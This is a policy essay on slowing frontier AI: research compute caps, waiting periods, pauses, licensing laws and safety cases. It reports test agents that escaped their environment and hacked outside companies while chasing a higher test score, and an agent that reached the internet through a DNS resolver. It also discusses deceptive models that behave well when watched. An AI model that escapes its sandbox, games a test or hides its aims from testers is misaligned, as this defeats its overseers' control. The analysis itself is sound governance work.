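Anthropic has taken two voluntary steps. One is an experimental commitment to a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimated that if a company kept this up while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland also thought the waiting period would be useful practice.

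Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company had raised its standards for alignment and security and needed time to meet them. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

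Lifland's model estimates a resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues while pretraining is paused, so the run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improvements in data and algorithms. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this unused progress a "software overhang" and warns that it could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumes.

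A company that ships its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and neither benefit depends on slower research. The episode shows that a temporary rule against starting large training runs would set the leading companies back by much less time than the rule lasted, unless it also slowed the research between runs.

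### Which limit would slow the leading companies more

A 15% cap looks far better than a waiting period, with a year of delay against two months, partly because the comparison is between a strict cap and a mild waiting period. A nine-month wait would often keep researchers more than one generation of models behind, and a 50% cap would barely affect a company that used 64% of its compute for capabilities research.

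In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo on LessWrong, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean judged caps to be "similarly good or slightly better" than lags. One of them also designed the compute cap proposal. They thought the difference was small enough that campaigners should push for whichever rule was more feasible. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits.

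Combining the two rules would stop a company from making up for fewer chips with a better model, or for a weaker model with more chips. Under a cap alone, the company can put its newest and best model to work on the permitted 15%, and every improvement in that model gets more research out of each chip. A waiting period alone blocks this, but the company can give the older model as many chips as it likes. Under both rules, it could still hire more people, but AI already appears to do far more to speed up research than hiring could.

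Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of new models to reallocating compute. He is mostly thinking of a system that bases each decision on an assessment of the model's risks, while Lifland and Dean compared rules that apply regardless of risk. So they disagree partly about whether restrictions should depend on evidence of danger, not only about compute. Like Hubinger, Amodei puts more weight on blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities than on capping compute.

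A waiting period is easier for companies to accept because it leaves their budgets alone and has little effect in any single month. Anthropic has already agreed to a short one. A cap would take away most of a leading company's research compute at once, so it would work faster but give companies more reason to resist it.

Both rules face the problem of defining capabilities research, and a waiting period makes one part of it harder. Westover and Sheffield can ignore activities that use very little compute, because such activities hardly affect a company's total. Under a waiting period, small uses matter, because a researcher might need only one conversation with a new model to get an idea that improves the next training run. Auditors could fairly easily catch large teams of AI agents running on a forbidden model, but they couldn't catch every useful suggestion. A waiting period would still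 remove most of the gain if that gain comes from thousands of agents working around the clock, as the scale of AI use inside the companies suggests.

elifland and romeo distinguish rules that restrict only a company's own use of a new model from uniform rules that also restrict outside use for AI research. If a company may sell a model before its own researchers can use it, competitors could use it for their research in the meantime. A uniform rule would prevent this but would require checks on what customers do.

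### Auditors with an employee's access

Both rules need people inside the companies who can see how the chips are used and which models are used for research. Lifland argues in the November 10 article on compute disclosures that even a waiting period, which does not mention compute, depends on a full account of it. An auditor cannot confirm that nobody is using a forbidden model without knowing about all the chips that could be running it. The log in Dean and Larsen's proposal would work for both rules, because it records the model behind each internal job and the hours the job used.

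Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

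METR's work at Anthropic shows what such access can add. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

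In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included. A regulator that had to wait for public releases would therefore learn about faster research only after the company had benefited from it.

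METR could examine the evidence but could not show most of it to the public. This problem may be smaller for a research compute cap, because the central claim is a percentage, which a company can publish without revealing how any method works. Descriptions of sampled projects would be more sensitive. A government could let its own officials see the full record, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

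Misreporting would remain the main weakness. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown once companies have a strong reason to get around it, but they argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then. Nobody has tested that figure at a company losing money because of the cap. The same error also matters more under a tighter cap. If 6% means a share of the company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap might really use 21%, still about a third of the original 64%. With a 5% cap, it might use 11%, and more than half of its actual research would go uncounted.

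A company can also end voluntary access whenever it wants. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which helps its independence, but it worked on terms that the company had agreed to. A cap or waiting period that made a company lose its lead would give it much more reason to restrict or end access than an assessment did. Evaluators would therefore need a legal right to continued access and a regulator willing to act on their findings.

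## Pauses in frontier development

A pause completely stops some frontier work, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition, whereas research compute caps and waiting periods let the work continue more slowly. How much a pause would slow the leading companies depends on which work stops.

| What stops | What continues | Would the leading companies keep improving? |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Research, data work, small runs, use of existing models | Yes, but more slowly, and they could save up gains for the next run |
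| All capabilities research | Safety research, service to customers | Barely, though they could go on buying chips |
| Release of new models | All work inside the company | Yes, at close to full speed |
| One dangerous line of work | Everything else | Yes, except in that subject |

A halt on large training runs does not restrict most sources of progress. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, according to an estimate from Lifland's model. Similarly, the naval building holiday stopped navies from building battleships but not from designing them.

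A ban on releasing new models mainly limits how widely they spread. A company that cannot sell its newest model can still use it for research, along with the chips that would have run it for customers. Lost revenue would eventually slow the company's progress, but at first outsiders would just know less about its models.

Only a halt on all capabilities research would stop the leading companies from improving their models. Like a compute cap, such a halt would need a definition of capabilities research, and that definition is disputed.

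### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, and founded xAI the same year. No leading company announced a pause in response.

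Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which test results would trigger a pause. If a model showed a dangerous capability, its developer would stop the work that led to it and tell the other developers, who would stop related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement between competitors to stop work might violate antitrust law.

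In 2026 AI companies themselves began to take up the idea of a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* reports that thousands of them had escaped their closed test environment and hundreds had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

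*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026 and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a pause, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not ask for a pause itself. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Asking for tools is easier than asking for a halt, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would support stopping.

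*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments.

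Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow, while Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). President Trump disagreed, and in mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Later that month he agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). By early November he was saying that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China.

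Some critics objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and argued against letting its chief executive set the pace. The talks on multiple-warhead missiles justify some of that suspicion, since each superpower offered limits that exempted the work it still needed to do. A leader's self-interest is a reason for someone else to write the terms, but it doesn't make a limit ineffective.

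### OpenAI stopped training twice

OpenAI halted some training for two weeks from late July, after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, also attributes the pause to preliminary evidence suggesting that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

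The new safeguards soon failed. On September 20, an agent under test that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and Micah Carroll, one of its safety researchers, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped".

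OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models and now barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after an 11-day pause.

The second halt was shorter but affected research more, because staff could not use the most capable models at all. The formula for waiting periods gives a rough estimate of the delay. If those models doubled the speed of research, 11 days without them set research back by about five and a half days, on top of the lost training time.

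OpenAI may lose more time from shifting computing away from training than from its two halts. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing away from training, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). Over a year, that equals 18 to 36 days of all the company's computing. The two halts together lasted about 25 days and stopped only some of its work.

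These episodes show that a leading company will stop for a few weeks at its own expense to fix a security problem, but they are poor evidence that one would stop for months. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, promising to do so "only when we are confident" in the additional safeguards.

### The case for a pause and the main objections

The argument for a pause has three premises: more capable models are more dangerous, developers would use the extra time well, and their rivals would stop too.

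Amodei's warning about a stronger swarm supports the first premise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage because their abilities were limited, not because anyone controlled them. Chen offered the more reassuring explanation that the known breakouts came from a few models tested in May and June under flawed procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. The September escape weakens that explanation because it happened after OpenAI had improved its controls.

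Even if the danger is real, a pause delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much risk the pause removes. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a one-year pause reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, more than AI could save in that year even if it prevented every death. The same calculation would lead someone who thinks a pause would barely change the risk, or that the risk is already tiny, to the opposite conclusion.

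Amodei thinks the second premise was the weak point of the 2023 letter. In his view, a pause made little sense then because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study. He believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

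That argument is also a reason to limit what a pause covers. If safety researchers need the best models, a halt on all use of those models, like OpenAI's in September, leaves them with much less to do. But exempting safety research would require a way to stop companies from relabelling other work as safety research.

Compute could also accumulate during a pause. The earlier estimates were that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms and data add another factor of three. If a pause stopped only large training runs for a year, the first run afterwards could be equivalent to one with about 12 times the compute of the last run before the pause. The companies would reach roughly the capability they would have had anyway, but in one jump, with no intermediate models to study.

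If a pause stopped all capabilities research, only the fourfold growth in chips would remain. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of a normal year's progress, and a company could recover it in its first large training run after the pause. This assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate and can use them all at once. To prevent a jump in capabilities when it ends, a pause would also have to restrict chip purchases or be lifted in stages.

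The third premise is the hardest to establish. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to go public, and AI stocks fell in the week the chief executives called for a slowdown.

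The companies say they would slow down if they could be sure their rivals would too. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each would keep racing even then. If the companies mean what they say, a credible way to check compliance would solve much of the problem between them, but otherwise they would also need penalties.

Foreign rivals are harder to include in a pause. A slowdown of one or two years by American companies alone would use up their lead of roughly four to eight months, unless their followers also slowed down because they had less to copy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's reply as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may justify a delay of a few months, but a two-year delay would require strict export controls or China's agreement.

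### Slowing down or stopping first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Martin attributes the industry's preference for pacing partly to fatalism. If someone will eventually build any possible technology, an indefinite pause cannot last, but a slower pace might still leave time for safeguards. This reasoning is weaker against a pause with an end date.

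Amodei also argues that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would cost countries little strategic advantage. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while "preserving each country's deterrent". The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because slowing AI would require restricting how fast it improves, and missile caps like SALT I's mostly failed to restrict improvements to missiles.

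Lifland and the AI Futures Project want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. They want governments to use that time to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, they would keep development as slow as possible without losing to China, and would try to slow China down too.

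The main disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland and his colleagues do not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so they consider an agreement with China essential.

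The weakest part of their plan is the signal to China. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, and Trachtenberg and colleagues found no evidence that American restraint on missile defence worked any better. A pause could still help if Chinese leaders fear AI themselves, since they would then have their own reasons to accept a deal. It would work less well if they saw the pause mainly as a chance to catch up.

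In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means as policy. This is a bigger problem for Amodei than for Lifland, because a stop requires a list of forbidden work, while a slower pace also requires a way to measure the rate of progress and someone to decide which rate is safe.

### The halt in cryptography research

The companies have also halted one narrow line of work at the government's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other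 things, that China might steal it.

The New York Times had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, and said that the NSA wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. Reuters then reported that all three had stopped. According to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which recounts the Reuters report, Anthropic had paused the work in October, Google's had nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI's pause became public on November 30.

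On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings, but did not mention a pause.

This halt was easier than a general one because it involved only three companies, cost them little business and covered a subject that is fairly easy to define. The government also has an agency with the expertise to judge the results. But a pause inside the companies cannot stop customers from using released models to look for the same weaknesses. The NSA is therefore considering limits on commercial users, as well as security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings.

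The halt does not stop the leading companies from improving their models. Finding flaws in encryption probably depends largely on general mathematical ability, which the companies continue to develop. When they resume the work, they may have better models than when they stopped. Others may also make the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such findings will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

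### How a pause would end

Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke wants an AI agreement to specify in advance what would justify loosening its limits, and considers seven approaches. The analysis assumes a cap on training compute, but the same approaches could apply to a pause.

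| Condition for loosening the limits | How well it tracks the risk | How easy it is to verify | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Members may dispute whether the events justify leaving |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Experts do not agree on how much is enough |
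| A condition that members write later | Not rated | Not rated | They may never agree on one |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the limits to stay could cause one |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It needs extraordinary cooperation and could become very powerful |

OpenAI's test for restarting was a version of the fourth condition, with the company as the only judge. An international agreement would need a judge that its members trusted. Finke considers a council of experts but warns that governments might see it as a threat to their sovereignty, since they could disagree with the council about which risks matter most.

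Finke recommends combining several of these approaches. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke would also raise the limits gradually, which would reduce the jump from accumulated compute.

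On most estimates of algorithmic progress, a five-year cap on training compute would lose much of its effect before it expired unless members kept tightening it. A five-year halt on capabilities research would not weaken in the same way, but companies would find it harder to tolerate.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest data centre construction so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Nearly three quarters of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements were longer. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

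The four months' notice gives much less protection against another member, the United States, because it and its leading companies already have the data centres. If it gave notice, those companies could spend the four months preparing their data and code, then start a large training run on the day the limits ended. Other members without comparable data centres could not build and fill them in the same four months.

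## Licensing and government power to block models

Under licensing, each company needs an official's permission before it takes a particular step. One company may therefore go ahead while another waits, whereas a pause stops the same work at every company it covers. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke licences.

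People now use the word for at least four powers, which would affect the leading companies very differently.

| Permission needed to | Closest precedent | What a refusal would stop | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate as a frontier developer | A bank's charter | All the work the licence covers | Only work outside the licence |
| Train a model | A construction permit for a nuclear reactor | One training run | Research, smaller runs, use of existing models |
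| Use a new model inside the company | The certificate an aircraft maker needs to fly a prototype | Research and other work with that model | Research with older models, further training |
| Release a model | Approval of a new drug | Sales and downloads | All work inside the company |

Requiring a licence to release a model makes sense if the concern is misuse, because criminals cannot use a model they cannot get. Like a pause on releases, it does little to limit capability gains, because the developer can keep using the model for research.

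Even if officials rarely refused, the time they took would matter. Suppose a review takes 30 days and the new model would double the speed of research. A review before internal use sets research back by 15 days, as would a 30-day waiting period. A review before release doesn't delay research. A review before training probably delays it by only a few days, because researchers keep finding improvements that the delayed run can use.

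A licence to operate could do more than the others because a government can attach conditions to it. Bank regulators tell banks how much capital to hold. An AI regulator could similarly cap research compute and withdraw the licence of a company that exceeded the cap.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

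Better algorithms have already weakened this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above it and DeepSeek-V3.2 is well below it, although DeepSeek-V3.2 is much more capable. The leading companies' largest runs, at around 10²⁶ FLOP, are still well above it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

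The EU AI Act lets the Commission block a model, but only on the European market. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on sale. Under its recitals, some models that a company uses only internally are also exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Even so, those duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market. An American company could train a stronger model, keep it out of Europe and use it at home to build the next one. A company might hold back a risky model to avoid losing European customers, but the Commission could not forbid the training run.

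### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model they release, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

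They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This gives California some information about unreleased models, but SB 53 gives the state no power to stop work on them. Training a dangerous model is not in itself a violation, but a company breaks the law if it fails to publish its framework, fails to follow it or makes false statements about risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

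New York's legislature went further in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them but will not be able to block a release or a training run.

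### The White House Accord

Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary steps. Newsday (2026) reported that a June executive order let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, if their developers agreed.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it has no compute threshold. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

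1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The first layer begins during training, so the Accord covers work that a release licence would miss. But every report ultimately goes to the company's own board, and no official can act on one. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Basu also reported that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the agreement only "a start".

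The government has since pressed harder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also says that a proposed federal licence for releases would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies may already treat the voluntary vetting as close to approval. The halt in cryptography research shows that the government can sometimes stop even internal work by asking. But a request is a weak basis for a long restraint, because a company can stop complying without breaking any law.

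None of these three laws, nor the Accord, would let an authority stop an incumbent from training a stronger model.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, would require federal testing of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would evaluate the models and could recommend changes, but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

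This agency is much weaker than the one Altman described to the Senate three years earlier. OpenAI also argued that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI, but the blueprint gives no public body that power.

Later that month, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision critique of the blueprint under OpenAI's own title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan points out that a model can be released if CAISI misses its deadline, so the evaluation binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up with them. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. CAISI would develop those measures later with the companies it evaluates.

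The blueprint would copy the state laws into a federal one and then override state rules on the same risks. Khan worried most about the timing, because Congress could cancel the state laws in a day but the new evaluation system might take years to build, leaving neither in effect in the meantime. Khan also questioned the plan to create a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories and the government might assess them faster and more independently itself.

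More staff would fix the missed deadlines, but a fully staffed CAISI still could not slow a leading company. The blueprint's most useful provision for slowing one is a separate requirement for periodic outside assessments of powerful internal models and of progress towards recursive self-improvement, because officials would need that information to set any limit on the pace of development.

### Amodei's two versions of a power to block

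Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block or reverse a model's release if it found the risk unacceptable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act were no longer enough, and proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.

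The June plan did not restrict internal use, so a developer could spend months using a model for automated research after the model had failed its test for that capability. The comparison with aircraft supports a stronger rule, one that applies before a product is ready for sale. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, and an American drug company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it first tries a new drug on people.

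By November Amodei had closed that gap. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

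Licensing would let a government stop a training run at a leading AI company, and the chief executive of one such company proposed it. Lifland supports this power. He expects many disputed decisions, but prefers them to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a weaker one for the worst risks, since nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe.

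### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several versions of a power to block models in 2026. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Such an order could stop a dangerous model, but it would not give the government a routine say over later models.

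A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, the most serious bills left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues compare three of these bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system, and let the government block dangerous models.

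Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a true release licence. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and have models tested before both internal and external use.

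The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, and require companies to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. These requirements would resemble conditions on a licence to operate, and could cover research compute, training compute and the use of AI researchers under one law. CAISI would still have to decide how to measure capability growth, and the estimates in METR's investigation of Anthropic varied widely.

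The draft's timetable is a serious weakness. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If the leading companies kept improving their models at the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier pace.

The table puts the main laws and proposals side by side.

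| Law or proposal | What triggers it | Could an authority block release? | Internal use? | Training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission's decision | Yes, in the EU | No | No |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue above $500 million for most duties | No | No, but companies report on its risks | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | No | No | No |
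| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Being among the most capable models, with no figure given | No | No | No |
| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | A compute threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Being a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Being a frontier model | Yes | Yes, through tests and standards | Yes, through emergency orders or limits on inputs |

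### Approval by safety case

A regulator that can block models needs a way to decide which ones to block. One candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator states its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each, and the regulator looks for gaps.

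In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main ways an AI company could support a claim that using a new model for its own research will not lead to a catastrophe. The company can show that the model is unable to do the damage, that controls around it would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Showing inability is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. Testers can check the controls by telling a model to defeat them and seeing whether it succeeds. Trust is the hardest to establish, because a deceptive model would also behave well when it knew people were testing it.

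Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding harmful aims and will approve it only if the chance falls below 1%. The evidence has to cut the odds that it is hiding them from 1:4 to below 1:99, a factor of about 25. If every safe model passes a certain test and half of the deceptive ones fail it, a pass halves the odds. Five such tests would be enough if their results were independent. But a deceptive model that recognises one test may recognise all five, in which case the last four add almost no evidence.

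Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, that governments should not rely on safety-case-based pacing to slow AI. Under the scheme Westover considers, outside auditors judge a company's case for deploying a model. If they find it unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has answered their objections.

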